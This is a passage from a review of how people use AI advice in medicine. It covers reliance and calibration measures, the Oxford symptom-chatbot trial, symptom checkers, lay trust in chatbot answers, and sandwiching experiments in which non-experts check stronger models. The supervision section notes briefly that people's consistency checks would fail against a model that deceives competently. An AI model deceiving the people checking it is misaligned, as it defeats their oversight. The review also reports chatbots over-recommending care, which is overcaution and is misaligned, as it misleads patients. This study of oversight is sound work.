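| Right | Wrong | 71 | 12 |
| Wrong | Right | 71 | 102 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 1 | 168 |

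The rate of helpful switching is the share of wrong first answers that people corrected when the AI was right, which is 71 out of 173 (41%). The rate of harmful switching is the share of right first answers that people abandoned when the AI was wrong, which is 12 out of 83 (14%).

These rates have different denominators, so to calculate the uplift, researchers have to divide both counts by the total number of decisions before subtracting. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* does this for inexperienced doctors reading children's X-rays. The AI led them to correct 4.1% of all diagnoses and change 1.5% from right to wrong, a net gain of 2.6 percentage points.

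To outscore the AI, people have to correct more of its wrong answers than they overrule of its right ones. The ECG clinicians corrected 72 and overruled 102, so they scored lower than the AI. In another of the seven studies, 21 endoscopists judged growths in the bowel from video clips. They were much easier to mislead than the ECG clinicians, with a harmful switching rate of 36%, but still achieved synergy. They scored 77% alone and 80% with the AI, which scored 73% by itself. They outscored it because they corrected 1,199 of its wrong answers and overruled only 424 of its right ones.

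Campagner and colleagues found synergy in three of the seven studies. They suggest there was none in the other four, where the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, because a strong AI discourages people from correcting it (the "dominance trap"). But their counts indicate that clinicians in those four studies fell behind the AI mainly by rejecting its correct answers. When the clinicians were wrong and the AI was right, they rejected its answer 59% to 84% of the time, perhaps because they had already committed themselves to an answer. They abandoned a right answer for the AI's wrong one no more than 16% of the time.

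### Published measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers often say that people rely on an AI appropriately if they follow it when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. But *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found no agreement on how to measure appropriate reliance.

Some measures record only how much people follow the AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two of them. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person changed to the AI's answer. For numerical estimates, researchers use the weight of advice:

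weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

If a doctor puts the chance of a brain bleed at 20%, the AI's estimate is 60%, and she then changes hers to 50%, she has moved 30 of the 40 percentage points between the two estimates. The weight she gave the AI's estimate is therefore 30 / 40, or 0.75. This weight doesn't show whether she was right to move that far.

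People who follow an AI equally often can differ widely in accuracy, as an example in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows. Suppose an AI is right on two thirds of yes-or-no questions and people follow it on two thirds. They score 100% if the answers they reject are all wrong, but only 33% if the answers they reject are all right.

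Ten of the 22 studies in the review used a pair of measures that take correctness into account. Relative AI reliance is the rate of helpful switching, and relative self-reliance is 100% minus the rate of harmful switching. The ECG clinicians scored 41% on relative AI reliance and 86% on relative self-reliance. Both measures are necessary because a change that improves one can worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples made people more likely to accept right advice but less likely to reject wrong advice.

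Another ten studies used an older definition, which counts a wrong final answer as over-reliance whenever the AI was also wrong, even if the person had already made the mistake. By this definition, the ECG clinicians over-relied on the AI in 180 of the 252 cases it got wrong, or 71%. In 168 of those 180 cases, they were already wrong before they saw its answer. The harmful switching rate of 14% is a much better measure of how often the AI misled them.

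The same counts confirm that the same cases can be hard for both people and AI. Before seeing the AI's answers, the clinicians were right in 71% of the cases it got right but in only 33% of those it got wrong. Their final score on the cases it got wrong was only 29%, but the AI had lowered it by just four percentage points.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual idea of appropriate reliance can also lead to a contradiction. The invented non-experts make 26 errors, 18 of them on questions the AI gets wrong, so most of their errors look like over-reliance. The other eight are on questions the AI gets right. If the non-experts always followed the AI, they would correct those eight errors and lose only two correct answers, which implies that they rely on it too little.

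Guo and colleagues resolve this by separately measuring how often a person chooses the AI's answer when the two disagree and whether she chooses it in the right cases. They compare her with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information, then with one who also has to follow the AI as often as she does.

The ECG study can roughly illustrate this if we take perfect hindsight as the ideal. In 256 cases, either the clinician's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. The clinicians chose the AI's answer in 83 of these cases and ended up right in 142. If they had followed it in the best 83 cases, they would have been right in 166. They lost 24 cases by following the AI on the wrong occasions and another 90 by following it too rarely. Guo and colleagues' method would give different figures because their ideal decision-maker has no hindsight. The distinction still matters because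 general encouragement to trust the AI could help with the 90 cases but not with the 24.

A rise in appropriate reliance may not mean better judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the overall share of appropriate responses by two to four percentage points. But participants overruled wrong advice about as often with explanations (38%) as without them (40%), and showed no sign of being better at telling right advice from wrong.

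### Whether confidence matches accuracy

People's confidence in an answer affects what they do next. If the student with the headache is 60% sure it is a hangover, he may still phone for advice, but if he is 95% sure, he will probably go to bed. A person is well calibrated if her confidence matches how often she is right, so that, for example, about 80% of the answers she gives with 80% confidence are right.

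The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so lower scores are better. Someone who gives 50% confidence on every yes-or-no question scores 0.25. In *ECG-based detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, a study of heart attack diagnosis, ChatGPT scored 0.230 and Gemini 0.400. Gemini's average confidence was 94% when it was right and 93% when it was wrong, so a user could learn almost nothing from its confidence about whether an answer was right. Some researchers add up the squared errors for both possible answers, which doubles the score, so scores are directly comparable only between studies that use the same formula.

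Another common measure, calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the differences between confidence and accuracy. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment on exam questions, it rose from 6 points without the model to 12 with it, even though accuracy improved. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* defines a simpler measure, the over–under index, as average confidence minus average accuracy. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, confidence rose from 54% to 80% with the model and accuracy rose from 57% to 75%, so the index rose from −0.03 to +0.05.

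An average can hide serious overconfidence in particular answers. When Bowman and colleagues combined the assisted participants' votes, 84 answers reached the maximum confidence of 99%. At that confidence, about one should have been wrong, but about 16 were.

Which of two systems is better can also depend on the measure. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models for Four-Class Benchmark*, a study of blistering diseases of the mouth, Claude had the better Brier score and Gemini the better calibration error. This can happen because the Brier score also improves when a system is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. A doctor who says "70%" every time and is right 70% of the time has no calibration error, but her confidence doesn't show which answers to check.

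People can get a good overall Brier score by deferring to the AI. In the experiment with law, medicine and an artificial language, some participants read the AI's arguments for both possible answers before talking to the chatbot. They did better than the others on questions the chatbot got wrong, but their overall Brier score was worse (0.376 against 0.329). Recchia and colleagues think this is because the others trusted the chatbot more, and it was usually right.

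Reporting confidence separately for right and wrong advice is useful. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice*, a study of workplace decisions, reports that participants' average confidence was 63% both when the advice was right and when it was wrong but confidently stated. Their accuracy was 53% with the right advice and 40% with the confidently stated wrong advice.

AI can also affect confidence without changing the answer. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists read mammograms, then reread them with AI. Their confidence changed in 19.2% of readings, but their classification changed in only 9.7%. No control group reread the mammograms without AI, so some of these changes may have come from the second look rather than the AI.

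### Weighting errors by severity

Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but sending home a patient with a brain bleed is far worse than sending a patient with a hangover to hospital. In another invented example, ten of 100 headache patients need emergency care. Without AI, lay people miss two of the emergencies and send 30 of the other patients to hospital unnecessarily, so they are right 68% of the time. With AI, they send only ten other patients to hospital unnecessarily but miss four emergencies, so their accuracy rises to 86% even though they miss twice as many emergencies.

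Researchers can count each missed emergency as equal to w unnecessary visits:

weighted errors = w × missed emergencies + unnecessary visits

The total is 2w + 30 without AI and 4w + 10 with it. These are equal when w is 10, so the AI helps if a missed emergency is less than ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, and does harm if it is more than ten times as bad. With Wu and colleagues' weight of 8 for a moderate error, the AI reduces the total from 46 to 42, but with their weight of 24 for a severe error, it raises the total from 78 to 106.

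The result also depends on how common emergencies are. If error rates stay the same but only one headache patient in 100 needs emergency care, missed emergencies become much rarer and unnecessary visits slightly more common, so the break-even weight rises from 10 to 110. Researchers often include many emergencies in a study to measure how often people miss them, so they have to adjust the totals to the real proportion of emergencies before deciding whether the AI does more good than harm.

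People will disagree about the weights, so it is safest to report the two kinds of error separately, along with the break-even weight. If AI makes both kinds of error less common, it helps on average whatever the weights are. This happened in the study of children's X-rays, where AI raised the share of patients with fractures whom doctors diagnosed correctly from 83.7% to 87.3%, and the share of patients without fractures whom they cleared from 90.7% to 92.4%.

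## Lay people using chatbots to assess symptoms

Missed emergencies and unnecessary visits often begin with a decision made at home, and many people now ask a chatbot before making it. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of the advice chatbots give patients, cites a KFF poll of US adults who get health information from AI. In that poll, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a provider. The most detailed trial of whether this helps is the Oxford trial by Bean and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026.

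### What the Oxford trial asked people to do

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses that begin at home, including a common cold, gallstones, a blood clot in the lung and the student's bleed on the brain. They revised each scenario until all three agreed on the right disposition. The scenarios address the participant as "you" and include irrelevant details, such as what the student is studying, so participants have to work out which facts matter.

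For each scenario they received, the 1,298 participants said which of five services they needed: self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, an accident and emergency department, or an ambulance. They also named every medical condition they considered relevant to that choice. Four more doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, had listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. The researchers pooled the four lists and counted a participant's answer about conditions as correct if it included at least one condition on them.

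The three chatbots were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. The control group used its usual sources.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant condition: model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Relevant condition: named in the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant condition: participant's final answer | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | at most 34.5% | 47% |
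| Right disposition: model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Right disposition: participant's final answer | about 43% | about 43% | about 43% | about 43% |

The chatbot users did worse than the control group at naming relevant conditions. A control participant's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of a chatbot user. heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement* reports that the control group scored 47%, which is consistent with that ratio. Control participants were also more likely to name the conditions that the doctors had marked as "red flags" because they were serious.

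All four groups chose the the correct disposition, or level of care, about 43% of the time, compared with 20% expected from guessing. Each comparison with the control group has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points, even if every response is treated as independent, so the chatbots may have slightly improved or worsened accuracy. People in every group tended to choose too low a level of care.

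On their own, the models were less accurate on disposition than on conditions. Llama 3 scored 48.8% on disposition, so a participant who copied its answer every time would have gained only about six points over the control group. Copying GPT-4o could have added more than 20 points, yet its users did no better than any other group. All three models scored above 90% on conditions, but most of that knowledge was missing from participants' answers.

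### Where the right answers got lost

GPT-4o named a relevant condition 29 percentage points less often in conversations with users than when it was given the whole scenario. The users' final answers named one less often still, by at least a further 31 points, so roughly half of the loss happened during the conversation and half after it.

To find out what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the information the model needed, though seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later. One person given the gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which a doctor would have asked. Others asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which can lead the model to focus mostly on stress.

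The models also made mistakes. One reply focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which were not central to the scenario. In another conversation, the chatbot told a participant in Britain to call an incomplete American phone number and then recommended the Australian emergency number. Twice, a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details.

The most extreme case involved the student's headache. Two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one mentioned that the pain had come on suddenly. GPT-4o told that participant to seek emergency care and told the other to lie down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat the difference in advice as inconsistency, although the missing detail was the most important fact in the case. The advice to lie down was dangerous even without that detail,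 because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis.

Participants then had to choose among the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbots named an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7% of those were correct. Picking at random from the suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants were hardly better than chance at identifying the correct ones.

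Participants lost no marks for listing wrong conditions, so one who wrote down everything GPT-4o mentioned would have been right about 66% of the time, much more often than the control group, although GPT-4o may have mentioned some conditions only to play them down. On this question, people deferred to the chatbot too little. Copying would be less useful to a real patient, who would still have to decide what to do about a list that is mostly wrong.

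A few participants handled the chatbot well. One held back a piece of information and used it later to check the chatbot's suggestions. Another, given a scenario about kidney stones, noticed that Llama 3 had misinterpreted the symptoms and steered it to the right conclusion. But two seem to have trusted the chatbot as they would a person, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

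### Exam questions and simulated patients as substitutes

A trial with 1,298 people is slow and expensive, so Bean and colleagues checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted its results.

In one test, the researchers took the 236 MedQA exam questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the scenarios. They compared each model's score on the questions for a scenario with the scores of the people who had used that model on it. The model's exam score was higher than its users' score for conditions in all 30 combinations of model and scenario, and higher than their score for disposition in 26 of 30. The exam scores were also largely unrelated to how well people did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

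The lack of a relationship is slightly weaker evidence than it looks. Only six questions dealt with tinnitus and ten with bleeding around the brain, and a score based on so few questions is partly luck, which hides any real connection. With only three models, the comparison is also mostly between scenarios. It suggests that a model's knowledge of pneumonia doesn't predict how well people with pneumonia symptoms will do when using that model, but it can't show whether a model with a much higher overall score would help people more.

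In the other test, a copy of GPT-4o played the patient. It received the scenario, talked to one of the three chatbots in simple language and then answered the same two questions. The researchers ran each pairing of scenario and chatbot ten times, for 300 conversations. The simulated patients chose the right disposition 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. A developer who relied on them would have expected far better results than real people achieved.

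Simulated patients' scores were also poor predictors of which scenarios people would find hard. A slope of 1 would mean that human scores rose point for point with simulated ones. The slopes for disposition were between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the chatbot, and those for conditions were zero or slightly negative. One reason may be that the simulated patients were too alike. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten chose the right disposition or all ten chose a wrong one. Simulated patients with different instructions, some vague and some hurried, might behave more like real users, but the trial didn't include any.

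### How far the Oxford result applies

The three models date from 2024, and newer ones have more medical knowledge. That can't help much with naming conditions, because even the weakest of the three scored 90.8% alone. To improve on the Oxford result, a newer chatbot would have to get more information from its users or present its conclusions more clearly. Better medical judgement could make a real difference on disposition, where the best model scored 64.7%. Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether gains on benchmarks will carry over to real users.

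The participants were acting and did not feel the urgency of a real illness, but they had an advantage over real patients because doctors had written down the important symptoms for them. The scenarios covered common conditions that people could describe in words, whereas a dermatology experiment discussed below tested lay people on skin disease.

The scoring method probably exaggerates how much lower the participants scored than the models, because listing several conditions gives more chances to match the doctors' pooled list, and participants usually named only one. This doesn't explain why the control group did better than the chatbot users, unless people who used search engines also listed more conditions.

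The study also compared the chatbots with a strong alternative, because the control group could use the NHS website, which advises British patients about British services. The same chatbots might have helped people in a country without such a site.

In a summary for the public, Bean and colleagues write that people are "better off using online searches or their own judgment". The trial supports this for naming conditions with the chatbots of 2024, but not for choosing care, where the chatbots made no measurable difference. It also doesn't show how well people do using only their own judgement, because the control group could search online.

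### Chatbots that lead the questioning

If users leave out important symptoms, a chatbot could ask about them. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), people put their own health questions to two chatbots, a standard one and one designed to seek more information. The standard chatbot asked no questions in 90% of its first replies, compared with 4% for the other. Overall, people preferred the chatbot designed to seek more information, but they were neutral about which they would choose for a future search.

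Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026), in *SymptomAI*, tested whether such questions make a chatbot more accurate. They randomly assigned users of Google's Fitbit app with real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation. Two asked the standard questions doctors learn to ask, such as when a symptom began and what makes it worse. The other two chose their own questions. Each version produced a list of possible diagnoses. In total, 13,917 people completed a conversation.

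A list of diagnoses counted as correct if its first five entries included the one the participant later reported receiving from a doctor or other provider. The four versions that asked questions averaged 28% higher accuracy than the one that let users lead the conversation. The versions with standard questions scored 78% and those that chose their own questions scored 72%, a difference that could be due to chance. A chatbot may therefore not need a fixed script as long as it keeps asking questions.

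This is good evidence that the chatbot's questions reduce the loss during the conversation. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not the user's decision, so their study can't show whether people made better choices. They attribute the drop in the Oxford trial largely to users giving incomplete or misrepresented information, although about half of the drop came after GPT-4o had named a relevant condition. Users could still be unable to pick the right answer from five, even if the chatbot asks excellent questions.

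The diagnoses are also uncertain. Only 1,228 participants, about 9% of those who completed a conversation, reported one, and some may have misremembered what they were told. Some had seen a doctor before they talked to the chatbot, which may have helped them describe their illness.

Breda and colleagues also found that the chatbot's lists were more accurate than lists by doctors who read the same conversations. The doctors couldn't ask questions, so the result doesn't show that the chatbot would be more accurate than a doctor talking to the patient. Google has separately tested its AMIE system with clinic patients, in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026).

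Structured conversations can also help people who have already decided to see a doctor. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial offered to 5,960 US adults through the Google Health app. Participants whose chatbot took them through set steps felt better prepared and more confident about what to ask than those whose chatbot had minimal instructions. Clinicians rated the structured chatbot's conversations as more comprehensive and about equally safe. Feeling better prepared doesn't show that participants understood their illness better.

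### A symptom checker that helped

In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how people respond to advice about symptoms. They gave 600 people in Germany a description of symptoms based on what a real patient had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom checker app, and chose again. The researchers had entered the symptoms into the tools themselves, so participants could not leave anything out.

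Ada raised the share of correct choices from 53.2% to 64.5%. ChatGPT made no difference (54.8% before, 54.2% after). Both groups had a second look at the case, so rethinking can't explain why only Ada's users improved.

Ada helped mainly with symptoms that people could treat at home. Participants recognised 13% of these cases before they saw its advice and 37% afterwards. With ChatGPT, the share fell from 16% to 8%. ChatGPT users recognised 68% of emergencies before they saw its advice and 91% afterwards, but few people had an emergency case, so this rise could be due to chance. When people changed their minds after seeing ChatGPT's advice, they mostly moved towards more urgent care.

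Interviews with another 24 people suggest why. One participant had been fairly sure that the symptoms weren't urgent, but found it confusing that ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. When advice conflicted with what people already believed, they tended to choose more urgent care. Some also complained that ChatGPT's advice was generic, and liked that Ada stated how many people out of ten or a hundred with these symptoms had each condition.

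Kopka and colleagues also counted how often people followed right and wrong advice, but their figures contain errors. For example, they report 38 out of 52 as 57% instead of 73%. The accuracy results don't depend on these counts.

The German participants were too cautious, while the Oxford participants tended to underestimate urgency. Whether lay people need reassurance or warning probably depends on the mix of cases, so a tool that helps in one study could do harm in another.

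Cheng (2026), in *2 Minute Medicine*, summarises research by Cotte and colleagues on what patients intended to do, and what care they sought, after using an AI symptom checker. The patients became less uncertain and used health services more appropriately. The tool may not explain all of the change, because people can also change their plans when their symptoms change or when they have had time to think.

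### Newer models and the missing trials

Most tests of newer chatbots leave out the user. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports its answers to 60 vignettes written by clinicians, each in 16 versions. The chatbot recommended too little care in 52% of emergencies. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but told patients with a life-threatening complication of diabetes to get checked within 24 to 48 hours. *CARE-Bench* reports that it also recommended too much care in 65% of cases that people could manage at home.

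According to Advisory Board (2026), OpenAI objected that the test didn't reflect normal use, in which people ask follow-up questions and give more context. The criticism is fair, but real conversations don't necessarily produce better advice. In the Oxford study, all three models named relevant conditions less often with real users than when given the full scenario.

Brown (2025), in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, got much better results from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both recognised all five emergencies in a set of ten simulated cases, while the NHS's online symptom checker recommended too little care for one. Five emergencies is a very small sample, but a chatbot that missed half of all emergencies would recognise all five only about 3% of the time. The cases were probably easier than those in the ChatGPT Health test, or the products differ.

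Language models working alone outperform lay people by less when judging urgency than when diagnosing. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of decisions about whether and where to seek care. Language models alone got between 58% and 76% right, and lay people alone got between 47% and 62%. Symptom checkers ranged from 12% to 90%, so Ada's success doesn't show that such apps help in general.

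A completed Chinese trial could address several of the objections to the Oxford trial. Veeva's *the diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration* lists it as a comparison of lay people using DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, with lay people using a search engine. All participants first answer without help. The plan, as Syfrah reproduces it, also includes comparisons with DeepSeek alone and with doctors. The trial has 6,360 participants, about five times as many as the Oxford trial, but its results don't appear to be public yet.

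### Whether lay readers can tell good answers from bad

People don't seem to realize how little a chatbot has helped them. In the Oxford trial, GPT-4o users were more likely than the control group to recommend chatbots for medical purposes, although they had done worse at naming conditions. Anne Reinhardt of LMU Munich told heise online that people quickly trust AI answers about health because they are easy to get and sound convincing.

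Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, tested this with 150 questions that patients had asked on HealthTap, a site where doctors reply. They had GPT-3 answer the same questions, and four doctors judged the accuracy of its answers. The researchers classed 56% of these answers as high accuracy and 44% as low, then showed lay people a mixture of them and the HealthTap doctors' replies.

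One group of about 100 people tried to guess whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50% to 53% of the time, which is no better than tossing a coin, and they were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. A second group rated the answers without knowing where they came from:

| Lay people's ratings | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
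| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judged the answer valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (out of 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (out of 5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (out of 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Understood the answer (out of 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |

People rated the low-accuracy AI answers about as highly as the doctors' answers, and said they were about as likely to follow them. Clear writing may be part of the reason. The doctors' answers, which came from HealthTap, were often clumsy and full of typing errors, and people found them harder to understand than either kind of AI answer.

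The accuracy labels are less reliable than they sound. An answer counted as low accuracy even if three of the four doctors said it was "maybe" accurate and the fourth said "yes". The doctors also knew that an AI had written the answers. Doctors who knew the source rated the AI's answers lower than the HealthTap doctors' answers, but six other doctors who didn't know the source found no significant difference in accuracy. Some of the "low accuracy" answers were probably acceptable, and people who trusted those weren't making a mistake.

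A third group saw a label that attributed all the answers to a doctor, to an AI, or to a doctor with AI assistance. The labels made little difference overall. People trusted the high-accuracy AI answers more when they thought a doctor had written them, but the doctor label did not increase their trust in the low-accuracy ones. Telling people that an answer comes from an AI is therefore unlikely to make them much better at spotting a bad one.

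Newer models write better answers, which makes differences in quality harder to see. In *Faithful or Just Plausible* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026), five doctors and ten lay people rated replies from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from an online medical forum. The doctors rated GPT-5 highest for accuracy, completeness and judgement of urgency, and lowest for potential harm. The lay people rated all three models favourably and about equally. They often found GPT-5's replies harder to understand when the doctors considered those replies more accurate and complete.

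This result is only suggestive, because there were ten lay raters, with an average age of about 25. They also answered different questions from the doctors, rating trustworthiness, clarity and how easy the advice was to act on, but not accuracy. The doctors flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of their ratings, so there were few obviously bad replies to reject. The researchers also limited the length of Claude's replies, which may have lowered its score for completeness.

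Experts and non-experts disagree more about a chatbot's answers when the answers are weaker. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (2026), a review, cites an experiment by Zada and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 answered incomplete questions like those people ask when they try to diagnose themselves. Experts and non-experts both judged the answer correct in only 31% of 94 cases, and the two groups agreed in 34%.

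## Non-experts checking the answers of a model that knows more

The lay people who rated weak chatbot answers as highly as doctors' answers could only read the answers. In a conversation, people can ask a chatbot for its reasons, or ask again in a new conversation to see whether its answer changes. Researchers who study AI supervision want to know whether such questioning lets non-experts get better answers than the model gives on its own, and whether they can tell which answers to trust.

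*What's the Difference?* (2026), a study of AI voices in self-diagnosis, notes that lay people have few independent grounds for checking what an AI tells them about medicine.

### An early success on general exam questions

In 2022, Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified sandwiching experiment. Their questions came from MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice practice questions for school, university and professional exams in many subjects, not only medicine. Four people each answered 100 questions with a chatbot's help and a different 100 without it. They got 75% right with the chatbot and 57% without it. The chatbot alone scored 66% at best. People and chatbot together therefore did better than either alone, but worse than experts, who were estimated to score 90%.

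The participants wrote in their notes that they learned to trust the chatbot on single facts and distrust its arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. They found it useful to ask for definitions and background facts before asking for help with the whole question, so that a wrong answer wouldn't influence them. They also asked the chatbot about each option in a separate true-or-false question, clearing its memory in between, to see whether its answers were consistent. The average conversation had about 11 turns and two memory resets.

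A chatbot can give consistent answers across conversations and still be wrong. One question was about which leadership style had produced the most work in a 1939 experiment. A participant asked about two of the options in separate conversations, and both times the chatbot ranked authoritarian leadership below a more democratic style. The participant chose "democratic", but the correct answer was "authoritarian".

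Bowman and colleagues excluded two strong participants, one of whom had answered these exam questions and scored 84% without help. Including that person would have raised the average unassisted score to about 63%.

The participants also saw the correct answer after each question. They probably learned few facts they could reuse, because the questions were varied and the participants' accuracy hardly rose between the first and second halves of the work. But they could see how often the chatbot was right and which of their strategies were working. Someone supervising a model that outperforms every expert would not get this feedback. Even with this feedback, using the chatbot raised the participants' confidence more than their accuracy.

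### Answering when you know and deferring when you don't

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed these data in 2025 and found that longer conversations were associated with lower accuracy. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on the questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a replication of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. People probably ask more about hard questions, so long conversations don't necessarily cause mistakes. But the pattern also fits a much simpler strategy than cross-examination, in which participants answer the question themselves if they know the answer and otherwise accept the chatbot's.

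A rough calculation shows how far that strategy could go. Suppose people know the answers to some questions and guess among four options on the rest. To score 57%, they would have to know about 43% of the answers:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.25 ≈ 0.57

Asked directly, without example questions or written-out reasoning, the chatbot also scored 57%. If people kept the answers they knew and copied the chatbot's on all other questions, they would score:

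0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 ≈ 0.75

This is the score they achieved, so the strategy could explain the whole gain. But the calculation assumes that people always know which questions they can answer, and that the chatbot is as accurate on the questions they can't answer as on the rest. It is probably less accurate on those, because some questions are hard for both people and chatbots. Some of the gain may therefore have come from skilful questioning.

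The strategy becomes less useful as models improve, because its advantage depends on people knowing things that the model doesn't:

gain over copying = share of questions people answer themselves × (their accuracy on those questions − the model's accuracy on them)

With the 2022 chatbot, the gain is 0.43 × (1 − 0.57), or about 18 points. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the gain falls to about two points. If people are right on only 90% of the questions they think they know, they lose two points by answering those themselves instead of using the model's answers. On all the other questions they accept the model's answer, so they never catch its mistakes there.

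### Two experiments with harder questions

Recchia and colleagues then designed an experiment in which prior knowledge would help less. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. On their own, the participants did little better than guessing. They then questioned GPT-3.5, which had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. The participants knew it was usually but not always right, and a tutorial taught them the strategies from the 2022 experiment.

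The non-experts scored 71%, against 75% for GPT-3.5's direct answers. They corrected 72 of the 192 answers that GPT-3.5 had got wrong (38%), but answered wrongly on about 100 of the 576 questions that it had got right (about 18%).

Participants contributed little to some of the 72 corrections. In 20 cases, GPT-3.5's replies during the conversation supported the right answer. In four others, the participant seems to have selected the opposite of the intended answer and been right by accident. In 40 cases, participants noticed contradictions in GPT-3.5's replies or worked out the answer from several of them, so careful questioning exposed about a fifth of its errors. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that is consistently wrong or one that deceives people competently.

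Before the conversation, half of the participants read two arguments written by GPT-3.5, one for each option. This group scored 73% and the other 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The group that read the arguments did clearly better only on the questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong, but they didn't do correspondingly worse on the ones it had got right. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and it used only one question per participant, so it needs repeating. It is still the most encouraging result of the experiment, because both arguments came from the model that people were checking.

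Recchia and colleagues do not report accuracy on the surgical questions separately, so their experiment does not show whether a model's answers are easier or harder to check in medicine than in law or Lojban.

The second experiment gave people more time and let them search the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain answered 48 questions each, 12 of them about surgery. For each question, they first estimated how likely each option was, then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. The participants then searched online for about 20 minutes, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of them also received six research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

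The research questions didn't help. People who received them averaged 73%, and the rest averaged 74%. Ten other people, who searched online without seeing any AI answer, averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment. The ten weren't randomly assigned and are too few for a precise comparison, but GPT-4's answers seem to have added little to what people could find for themselves.

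Online research also made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, even in a later group who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what you already believe. If a chatbot tells the student with the headache that he has a hangover, he may search for "hangover headache" and find many pages correctly saying that hangovers cause headaches, but these don't help him decide whether he has a bleed.

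Another possible explanation is that GPT-4 made its mistakes on questions where much of the online evidence is misleading. In that case, even an unbiased searcher would become more confident in the wrong answer. A larger group searching without GPT-4's answer could help distinguish between the two explanations.

The only separate result for surgery concerns the research questions that GPT-4 wrote for the 12 cases it got wrong. Experts thought that 10 of the 18 surgical questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction, compared with 18 of the 54 on other subjects. The surgical questions covered only three cases, so this is weak evidence that the model gives better guidance in medicine than in other subjects.

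### Letting two models argue

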